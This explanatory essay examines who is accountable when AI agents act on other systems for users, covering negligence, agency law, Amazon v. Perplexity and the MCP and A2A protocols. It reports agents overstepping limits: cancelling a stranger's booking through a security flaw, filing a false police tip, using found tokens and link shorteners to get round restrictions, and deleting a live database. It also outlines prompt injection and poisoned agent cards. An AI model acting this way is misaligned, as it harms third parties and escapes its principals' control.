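# Accountability when an AI agent operates other machines and software for its user

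## From a user's instruction to an action on another machine

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent fills in forms, spends money, writes to other companies' software and sends commands to machines, choosing most of these steps without asking. Many of the systems it operates belong to somebody other than the user. Lawyers and engineers who work on agent accountability try to determine who, if anyone, must explain, correct and pay for the damage when one of these steps causes harm.

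*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and industry representatives, describes how AI agents are usually built. A large language model plans and picks the next step, and tools, which are mostly conventional code, carry it out. The model's choices can vary from one run to the next, but the tools do exactly what the model selects.

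### The worked case

In a hypothetical example, Maya is riding in her car one morning with its automated driving system switched on. While on, the system's hardware and software perform the whole driving task. She tells her personal agent to get her to a tyre shop by 9:00.

The agent opens the shop's booking page in a browser where Maya is already logged in, clicks through it as she would, books a slot and accepts a £60 cancellation fee. It then exchanges messages with an agent that the shop runs, and the two agree on a different entrance. Finally, it sends the car a new destination through the carmaker's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another.

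The route to the new entrance leaves the roads where the car may drive itself. The car issues a transition demand, which gives the person inside a limited time to take over the driving. At that moment Maya is answering the agent's requests on a screen. She responds late, the car stops, and a cyclist is injured.

Her instruction did not mention a fee, an entrance or a route. Much else is unknown, including whether any component malfunctioned, exactly what the screen showed her, and how the cyclist's accident happened.

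In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described an Australian man who wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class. His AI assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it discovered that one customer could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, issued a notice on 11 August, a day after ABC News reported the case. ASD (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Agents may also negotiate with other agents in everyday transactions. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, describes a hypothetical holiday-booking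 agent that agrees a room and price with a hotel's agent with no person watching.

### The parties and what each controls

IMDA's working group sorted the companies and people involved with an agent by what each can change. The table applies a version of that scheme to Maya's morning.

| Party | In Maya's case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model inside her agent | It controls the training, the safety tests and the limits built into the model. |
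| Tool provider | The supplier of the browser controller | It controls how the tool carries out a chosen click or request, and which ones the tool will refuse. |
| Agent provider | The company that supplies her personal agent | It chooses the model and tools, writes the standing instructions, and decides when the agent must stop and ask. |
| Deployer | The tyre shop, which runs an agent for its own business | It decides what job its agent does, with what permissions and under whose eye. |
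| User | Maya | She controls the goal, the accounts she opens to the agent, and her answers to its requests. |
| Target operator | The operator of the booking site; the carmaker | Each decides which commands its system accepts, from whom, and what the system does with them. |
| Injured third party | The cyclist | The cyclist controls nothing in the chain. |

One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that trains a model may also sell the agent built on it. Maya could arguably count as a deployer too, since she set the agent's goal. IMDA's group considered calling the consumer in its own hypothetical case a deployer but classed her as a user, in line with the EU's AI Act, which does not treat personal, non-professional use as deployment.

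Target operators are harder to classify. The Singapore group counted a cloud company whose servers an agent had broken into as an affected third party with "limited control", though it also asked whether businesses that agents use should start protecting themselves against agents. The carmaker in Maya's case was more directly involved, because it published the API and its software accepted the destination.

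Parties at the top of the table have the most control over an agent's basic behaviour, while those further down know the most about the particular task. IMDA observes that the model developer shapes how the agent reasons but has little knowledge of where it will be used. Maya's model developer doesn't know about the tyre shop. Maya knows why 9:00 matters, but she can do very little about how the model weighs arriving on time against staying on roads where the car can drive.

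### Causing, answering, paying and preventing

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. Maya's case calls for a slightly different division, because the person who caused a harm, the one who must explain it, the one who must pay for it and the one who could have stopped it may all be different.

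Causing a harm is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory in which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. It need not be the only cause or the main one. By that test, nearly everyone in Maya's chain could be a cause, and so could software. Her instruction, the shop's change of entrance, the command to the car and the late response could all belong to the same sufficient set.

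Accountability means having to explain what one did and correct it. In the standard definition, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, it is "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies this definition to AI agents. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same structure in Magna Carta, under which four of 25 elected barons could put a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by the threat of force. For Kun, judgment and sanction matter because they lead to changes in the AI. In Maya's case, the forum might be a court, a vehicle regulator or the carmaker's own safety board, and each would ask for different explanations.

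Liability here means having to pay compensation. Liability and accountability can each occur without the other. An insurer may compensate the cyclist while nobody learns why the car accepted that destination. A regulator may also make the carmaker explain and rewrite its software without the cyclist receiving any money.

Who could have prevented a harm is a factual question, but many arguments about who *should* be liable depend on it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act in their users' accounts, proposes assigning responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. It suggests holding the agent provider responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, the platform for careless authentication and security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. Much of what happened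 in Maya's morning may not fit any of these categories, because her instruction was honest, the agent was arguably still doing what she had asked, and the carmaker's API may have received a valid command.

A person's position can also be mistaken for real power to prevent an outcome. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn against the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who lacks meaningful control and serves mainly to absorb the blame. Porter and colleagues likewise hold that people should have only duties they can practically perform, and they give instantaneous takeover of an automated vehicle as an example of one that nobody can. Maya was in the driver's seat, but how much she could have done depends on how many seconds she had and what was competing for her attention.

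### Contract, negligence, strict liability and agency

English and Singapore law share a common-law tradition, and under both, a claim after an accident like this one would rely mainly on four sets of rules.

A contract is an agreement whose terms a court will enforce. Companies use contracts to decide in advance who bears which loss. Tomašev and colleagues describe liability passing back along a chain of contracts, so that if a subcontractor's work fails, the customer claims against the firm it hired, and that firm claims against the subcontractor. Maya has agreed terms with her agent provider, and the booking may give her a contract with the shop. But ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it, a rule called privity, so the cyclist, who has no contract with anyone in the chain, ordinarily can't claim under these contracts.

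Negligence can apply between people who never made an agreement. A person is liable in negligence when the law required them to take reasonable care, they failed to do so, and the failure caused damage of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The modern English rule grew out of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the person who drank it could sue the maker even though the two had never dealt with each other.

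Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant must still prove damage and connect it to the defendant. Under product liability, the most common modern form, the claimant must also show that the product was defective. In an older example, *Rylands v Fletcher*, the court held a landowner liable when water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, regardless of how careful the landowner had been.

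In the law of agency, a legal agent is a person authorised to deal with outsiders on behalf of another, the principal, who is bound by those dealings. An office manager who orders tyres for the firm's vans is an example. Maya's software is not a legal agent, because a legal agent must be a person in law and no legal system treats an AI system as one. For the same reason, nobody can be *vicariously* liable for an AI system, that is, answerable for its wrongs as an employer is for an employee's. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports this as the conclusion of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of existing law published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. An employer is still liable for an employee who commits a wrong while using AI. But for the AI agent's own acts, lawyers have to look for another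 basis for holding a person or company liable. IMDA's group discussed whether rules borrowed from agency might supply one before it turned to contract and negligence.

### Why agents strain these rules

Accountability is hard to assign partly because so many parties are involved. The Law Commission points out that different companies may collect the data, train the model, adapt it, write the surrounding software and sell the result, possibly in different countries, and that it is unclear which of them owes a duty of care to the person ultimately affected. IMDA's group identified a problem of principle, that even a court with all the facts may not know how to divide the blame, and a problem of proof, that cost and trade secrecy will keep the facts out of reach in many disputes. The chain grows longer when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect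 a user to audit an agent several links away. They suggest contractual "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent would either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human for new authority.

When an agent acts for a user, people make fewer of the decisions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, whereas much of the law depends on what some person knew, intended or ought to have anticipated. IMDA's group thought that where the agent does as instructed, courts can attribute the act to whoever gave the instruction. Where it departs from the instruction, or carries it out in a way nobody expected, there may be no human intention behind the act. Messages can also lose their context along the way. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of requests that an agent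 carries out without scrutiny because none of them breaks a rule. Each request in Maya's chain looks harmless by itself: a time, an entrance, a destination. But at some link, the chain lost the crucial fact that she was sitting in a car that could not drive itself all the way there.

Lawyers disagree about how much is new when an agent does something that nobody chose in detail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that negligence fits users badly because they often cannot foresee what an agent will do, although they can foresee the steps that a task plainly requires. IMDA's paper records the reply that the law generally requires only the *type* of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. The Law Commission takes this reasoning further. It writes that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", so perhaps every harm from an unpredictable system is foreseeable and the test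 no longer distinguishes one case from another. Even then, a defendant who took all reasonable precautions would not be negligent, so if everyone was careful, the victim of a foreseeable injury could have no one to claim against in negligence.

The Law Commission calls such an outcome a "liability gap" but does not assume it is a defect, since the law already leaves some losses with the people who suffer them. According to Whittaker, who sat on its expert group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more confident that existing English law is adequate. Most of the Singapore group, which included employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, also thought that contract and negligence law may cover many cases. Its members disagreed about proof. Some thought the difficulties were those of any technical dispute and that courts would learn to handle them, while others thought a claimant might find it nearly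 impossible to show what had gone wrong inside a trained model.

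## Agents that act through a screen and the user's own login

Maya's agent booked her tyres through the shop's ordinary booking page, in a browser where she had already logged in. It is a computer-use agent, a program that reads a screen and clicks and types as a person would. Such an agent can try anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, so website operators do not have to build anything for it. They may also never learn that an agent was there, because it uses the same pages as a person.

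### Screenshot, command, click

A computer-use agent repeats a short cycle. Code on Maya's machine captures an image of the browser window, and the agent provider's software sends it to the model with her instruction, the provider's standing instructions and a record of the steps so far. The model returns a structured command, such as clicking at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down, or typing a phone number. The browser controller carries out the command, and the code captures an image of the updated page to start the next cycle. The process ends when the model signals that the task is finished, when the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps, or when the provider's software makes it stop and ask Maya.

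The model can tell what a click did only from the next screenshot. If a button marked "Continue" commits Maya to the £60 cancellation fee, she is already committed by the time the confirmation page appears. Anthropic ran into this problem when testing its Claude models. It had told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The screenshot also mixes the site's own text with whatever strangers have posted there, so anyone who can write on a page can try to slip commands to the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

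Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 50-step task only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Real agents do better because they often notice a mistake when they see the next screenshot and go back, but they can do this only when the target system lets them undo the step.

OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for these agents, sets several hundred tasks in real desktop programs and websites and checks the state of the machine at the end. When it came out in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for its GPT-5.4 model on a corrected version of the test, and stronger models have come out since. These scores count finished tasks and leave out most of the other things the agent may have opened or changed along the way.

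### What the website receives

When Maya logs in, the booking site gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data containing a secret string. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, and the site treats every request that carries it as hers. The agent uses the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie and come from the same internet address. The site's log will show that Maya's account accepted the fee, but the request ordinarily doesn't record whether she or the agent pressed the button. A site operator who wants to detect agents has to rely on clues such as unnaturally regular timing, many of which an agent provider can disguise.

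The agent can also do anything the account allows. Maya wanted one booking, but her login may also let her change her card details or cancel other appointments, and the site has no way to detect that she meant to allow only the booking. Engineers are trying to solve this with delegation credentials, signed records of who authorised which agent to do what, and until when.

### Three failures and who could have stopped them

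At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The company had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any "destructive" submission, but it had not forbidden submitting forms in general.

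The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it in a review of old test records on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic was the model developer, agent provider, deployer and user here, so it controlled nearly every means of prevention. It could have forbidden form submissions, run the test on copies of the pages, or had someone check each day's submissions. The police had few options because, as Novaknown points out, a tip box can't distinguish example text from testimony, and stricter identity checks might deter witnesses who want to stay anonymous.

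Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with other cases from its tests and internal work. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company groups them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a token or fee that guarded some data;
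- using link-shortening services to get past a limit in the model's own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites that Anthropic's agents used during model evaluations belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, describes an agent that couldn't open a practice form and went to the real one. Another agent found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly. The form submissions occurred in runs of OSWorld, among other places. Novaknown adds, from press reports, that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that none went further. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal.

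Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) gives the company's definition, which is that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit this well, since nothing seems to have blocked the agent. Anthropic's more specific explanation, that Claude appeared to be producing example content, is more plausible and suggests that the instructions were partly at fault. According to Park, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its test tasks had clearly stated the target, permitted actions and network limits. It also accepts that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and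 monitoring measures.

In the Australian fitness-class case of August 2026, the operator of the booking system could have prevented the stranger's removal outright by fixing the flaw that allowed it, which a dishonest human could also have used. The agent provider could have made the agent ask the user before changing anyone else's booking, and the user could then have refused.

In April 2026, a coding agent did more damage, using a credential that nobody had meant to give it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, described the episode in a public post. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send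 a single deletion command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the live customer database and its backups. Railway later recovered the data.

The deletion didn't involve a screen, but the agent had inherited authority much as an agent in a logged-in browser does. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but Railway's system also let the token delete databases. Railway could have issued narrower tokens, delayed the deletion or stored backups elsewhere. Cursor could have blocked destructive commands until a person approved them. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup with another company. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway.

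### Amazon v. Perplexity

An operator can fix flaws like these one by one, or it can try to keep agents out altogether. Amazon tried to keep out the Assistant, an optional agent in the Comet browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The Assistant can shop on Amazon for a customer who asks. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025.

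Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and on a similar Californian law. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to prove under the federal act: that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in loss within a year.

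On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She thought it a close question whether Amazon would win. But according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation. In her view, the customers' permission was no substitute for Amazon's. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported on 2 April that the court had put the injunction on hold, following an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

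On 4 August, a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either statute, because the customer "accesses" Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, sets out the route of the data on which the panel relied:

1. Comet runs on the customer's own machine, and the browser there fetches the page from Amazon.
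2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of what the browser displays and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for the next action on the page.
4. The Assistant performs the action in the customer's browser, which exchanges any further data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers exchange data with the customer's machine and never with Amazon's. The panel concluded that Perplexity itself had not accessed Amazon's computers, because "access" in the CFAA means entering a computer system.

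Amazon also argued that Perplexity gained access through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers directed its clicks. The panel replied that the customer is the one who gains access, with the Assistant's help. The panel also ruled out the Assistant itself as the intruder. The act applies to "whoever" gains access, which the panel took to mean a person, and it classed the Assistant as a tool, however advanced.

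The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties, and Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The panel distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine. Some agent providers run the browser in their own data centres and log in there for the customer. If Perplexity had built the Assistant that way, the instructions, screenshots and clicks could have been the same, but the requests to Amazon would have come from Perplexity's computers. Cooley expects such agents to carry more legal risk, and WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to avoid direct connections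 between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

The route does not reliably indicate who controls the agent. In both designs, the provider's model chooses the clicks, and the customer may see none of them before they happen. A provider can reduce its exposure to hacking claims by moving the browser onto the customer's machine, but this does not make the clicks safer. The panel seems to have recognised this problem, because it left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself "access" a site.

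On this reasoning, Maya would be the person who accessed the tyre shop's booking page, even if she never looked at it. But the panel limited its holding to "access" under the two hacking statutes and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon. It did not address who must pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. Claims in contract and tort remain open, and a developer defending a tort claim in California could not argue that the AI system caused the harm autonomously, because a state law, AB 316, bars that defence. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had suffered $5,000 in loss. The panel was also judging Amazon's chances on an early record, before any trial.

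Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer, had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he took the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a sign that the court agreed with him. The case went back to the district court and was still pending there as of 10 September 2026, according to ZwillGen.

### Whether a platform may refuse an agent its customer has authorised

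Amazon's case for refusal rests largely on concealment and security. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a person and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. A screenshot of an account page can include a home address and past orders, and Amazon's security no longer protects it once it leaves the customer's machine. If Amazon can't tell which sessions belong to agents, it can't set separate limits for them or adjust the fraud checks it designed around human behaviour.

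To obtain the injunction, Amazon had to show harm that money could not later repair, and its evidence did not persuade the Ninth Circuit. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, but the panel found this argument weak and abstract. The panel was not convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns either. These findings concern one company's evidence at an early stage, so a site could still have a good security reason to turn an agent away. The Australian booking system, for example, would have been safer without an agent.

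Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill, which enters an address or card number for the user. Both automate work for the user's benefit, but the comparison is less convincing on control, because autofill does not decide what to buy. Perplexity also described Amazon's reading of the CFAA as an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering.

Civil-liberties groups also supported Perplexity's reading of the statute. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the ACLU of Northern California filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's interpretation. Jake Karr, a staff attorney at the Institute, called the ruling a win for user control and for independent journalism and research on how platforms shape public debate. He objected to stretching computer-crime law to punish tools that automate people's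 access to their own information.

One can accept that objection and still think a shop may choose whom it serves. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its private terms of service. But such terms bind customers more readily than agent providers, because the customers agreed to them. A platform that enforces a ban through its terms may suspend the account of someone like Maya while the company that designed the agent carries on as before.

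*Delegation Rights*, the economic analysis of agents in users' accounts, seeks a position between giving the platform a veto and leaving the choice entirely to the user. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use privileges she already holds. The right would be revocable and limited to the scope of her account. It would cover only the means of using the account, which would remain hers, so the agent provider would gain no claim to the platform's data or to a special API.

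The argument for such a right begins with investment. A user spends time setting up an agent, a provider spends money adapting it to a particular platform, and the platform spends money on security. The three then bargain over the gains. In the paper's model, they divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. If the platform can shut the agent out, the user and provider get little if bargaining fails. They expect the platform to take much of the return, so they invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

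Giving the user an unconditional right to delegate eases that problem, but the agent provider then spends too little on preventing harm to the platform or to strangers, because it does not bear the full cost of that harm. The paper's solution, "Certified Delegation", sets a ceiling on an agent's expected risk. An agent below the ceiling gets protected access. The platform may not refuse such an agent merely for being automated, but it may exclude any agent above the ceiling.

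In simulations with 14 variants of the model, a platform veto reduced the provider's investment every time, and certification did better than both alternatives in 13. A less obvious prediction, that riskier settings call for a stricter ceiling, held in only 11. The researchers chose the values behind these results and did not measure them in any market, so the results support the logic of the trade-off but don't measure how much a real shopping site would gain or lose.

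The best rule may also differ between platforms. Using Amazon v. Perplexity as its example for shopping, the paper argues that an agent that compares prices and products has considerable benefits. Its contrasting example is the dispute between WeChat, a Chinese messaging platform, and Doubao, an AI assistant. An agent in a messaging account reads messages from friends and colleagues who have not agreed to its use, and it may send replies that they take to be personal. The paper therefore gives more weight to the platform's objections in that setting. Even on a shopping site, it would not treat permission to compare products as permission to pay for them. Maya's agent would have needed wider permission to accept the £60 fee than to look for a free slot.

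To be certified, an agent would have to meet requirements such as collecting only the data it needs, respecting limits on how often it sends requests, and logging what it did and with whose authority. It would also have to stop when the user withdraws permission, and disclose that it is automated where this matters to the platform or the people it deals with. The platform could suspend a certified agent for documented breaches, but it would have to log its reasons, and the provider could appeal.

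The paper assigns responsibilities to these roles, going beyond the division between provider, platform and account holder described earlier. An agent provider would answer for missing logs, misleading claims of compliance and failing to respect a user's withdrawal of permission. A platform would answer for arbitrary exclusion, presenting favouritism towards its own products as security, and refusing valid delegation credentials. The certifier would answer for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews. Where the platform competes with agent providers, the paper leans towards certification by independent auditors under public supervision, because a platform that certifies its rivals has a conflict of interest and a government body may be too slow.

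In the fitness-class booking, this division would probably make the agent provider responsible for an action outside the user's permission and the booking operator responsible for negligent security. The paper does not say how they should split the cost, and it says that its model yields no unique liability rule. The scheme also requires websites to recognise certified agents, but an ordinary click sent through Maya's browser carries no certificate for the site to check.

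## Agents that act through APIs and other agents

Unlike a click, an agent's API call can include a credential that names the user, the agent and the permission the user gave. Two open protocols set the format for many such calls. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, connects agents with different owners.

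Under both specifications, developers have to meet every "must" to follow the protocol, can set aside a "should" for a good reason, and can treat a "may" as optional. Many of the rules that would protect Maya are only "should" or "may" rules.

### Calling a tool through MCP

Suppose the tyre shop runs an MCP server, a program that offers its booking functions to agents. Maya's agent contains an MCP client, the code that communicates with such servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, defines the exchange:

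1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, such as `create_booking`, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the arguments that the tool accepts, such as a time and an entrance.
3. The model picks a tool from the list and fills in the arguments, and the client sends them to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

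If the arguments are unusable, perhaps because the date has passed, the server can return an explanation so that the model can correct them and try again. It can also request more information before finishing the call. These checks catch a malformed time or a missing field, but not an entrance that exists but is wrong for Maya's car.

A server must validate what it receives, control access and limit how often clients call its tools. The rules on human oversight are weaker. A person should always be able to refuse a call, and the application should show the user the arguments and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. But the protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, so an agent provider could let the model accept the £60 fee without asking Maya and still use MCP. A tool provider can attach notes about a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Clients must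 treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server, since a dishonest provider could describe a deletion as harmless.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. For servers that use it, the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) relies on OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask people whether an app may use their account. The shop's server rejects the agent's first request and lists the required permissions, called scopes. The client opens a login page, where Maya approves them. An authorisation server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request. If a tool needs another scope, the server refuses the call and lists the missing scope, and the client should then ask Maya to approve it.

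These rules cover servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that communicates directly with the client on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from the surrounding system. This is convenient, but the outcome then depends on which credentials happen to be there. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in an unrelated file.

Scopes also tend to be broad. One called `bookings.write` might cover every booking Maya could make, at any price. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a finer check, in which the server or a gateway in front of it compares each call's arguments with a policy before the tool runs. A policy could then allow bookings but refuse any fee above £20. The proposal is a draft, and somebody would still have to write the policy.

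### Instructing another agent through A2A

The shop's agent publishes an agent card so that other companies' agents can send it instructions. The card is a file, usually at a standard address on the shop's website, that gives the agent's name, its skills, where to send requests and how to log in. Maya's agent reads the card and sends a message. The shop's agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed", "rejected" or "input required". The task's output, such as a booking confirmation, is called an artifact. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that now oversees the protocol, describes the rest of the specification as detail about how to transport these four objects (the card, message, task and artifact).

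The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents cooperate without seeing each other's memory, plans or tools. Companies can therefore keep their methods private, but Maya's agent can't check why the shop's agent chose a different entrance. The two agents may also interpret the same word differently. Ghumare (2026) points out in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that cards describe skills only through names, tags and examples, so a model usually has to judge whether a skill fits the job. If the shop's agent takes "drop-off point" to mean anywhere with parking, it can complete the task as it understands it and still send Maya somewhere her car can't drive itself.

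The shop's agent must authenticate the sender of every request. It must also check permission for every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains, so that a stranger who learns a task's identifier cannot use it to read or cancel the task. But the specification leaves each operator to decide what an authenticated client may do.

The body of an A2A message also omits the user's identity. The A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* assigns identity to the web connection that carries the message. The shop's agent may therefore be able to verify that a request came from Maya's agent provider but not that it was for Maya. Some companies add the user's identity themselves. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* documentation shows a user identifier and a signed token for each task travelling alongside the message. Permissions also vary. In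 Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a client needs one of the same two general scopes whether it is reading a task or deleting a notification setting.

A false agent card can cause an agent to send requests to the wrong address. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* describes "shadowing", in which an attacker imitates a legitimate agent, and "context poisoning", in which the card contains malicious text. Ghumare explains that a shadow card may copy a trusted one and change only the address for requests, while a poisoned card hides commands to the model in its descriptions and examples.

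A digital signature offers partial protection. The shop computes it from the card's contents and a private key that only the shop holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the card. Signing is optional in A2A, and clients are advised but not required to verify signatures. A fraudster can also sign their own card. As Ghumare notes, a client that has verified the signature must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, and A2A has no standard registry to consult.

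The protocol does give agents a way to ask for more authority. If the shop's agent needs approval for the fee, it can change the task's status to "authorisation required" and explain why. Maya's agent can answer the request or pass it to her. Changing the status does not grant permission, and approval for one request does not automatically cover later messages. If the shop's agent had used this option, Maya could have refused the £60 fee. But the protocol does not require either agent to recognise that the fee needs her approval.

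### From a shared password to a delegation credential

The simplest way for Maya to let software use her account is to give it her password. As with a logged-in browser, the service then can't distinguish the agent from her or limit it to one task. To withdraw the agent's access, she has to change the password, which also cuts off anything else that uses that password.

An access token is safer because it can limit the agent to certain actions at one service for a short time. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Short lifetimes reduce the damage from theft, but the Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents may keep working long after the user has left. A client can then use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

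An access token may still name only Maya, even when her agent uses it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another that can also name whoever is acting. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only Maya, so the receiving service treats the agent as her. With delegation, the token names Maya as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the service can identify the agent as acting for her.

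To request a delegation token, the agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents Maya and another that represents itself. The server checks both. Maya's token may include a field called `may_act`, which names the agent that she allows to act for her. Even if it does, the server decides whether to issue a token that names both Maya and the agent, so an agent provider can't guarantee that the agent will get one.

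### Three hops from Maya to the booking service

Maya's original instruction contained no limits. Suppose this time she tells her agent to accept no fee above £20 and to choose only an entrance her car can reach by itself. Suppose also that everyone involved trusts the same login service, which issues all the tokens. Her agent exchanges the token she approved for one addressed to the shop's agent. The shop's agent exchanges that for one addressed to the booking service.

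| Field | Maya to her agent | Her agent to the shop's agent | The shop's agent to the booking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | Login service | Login service | Login service |
| User (`sub`) | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Recipient (`aud`) | Login service | Shop's agent | Booking service |
| Actor (`act`) | None yet; `may_act` names her agent | Her agent | Shop's agent, with her agent nested inside as the earlier actor |
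| Permission (`scope`) | `bookings.write` | `bookings.write` | `bookings.write` |
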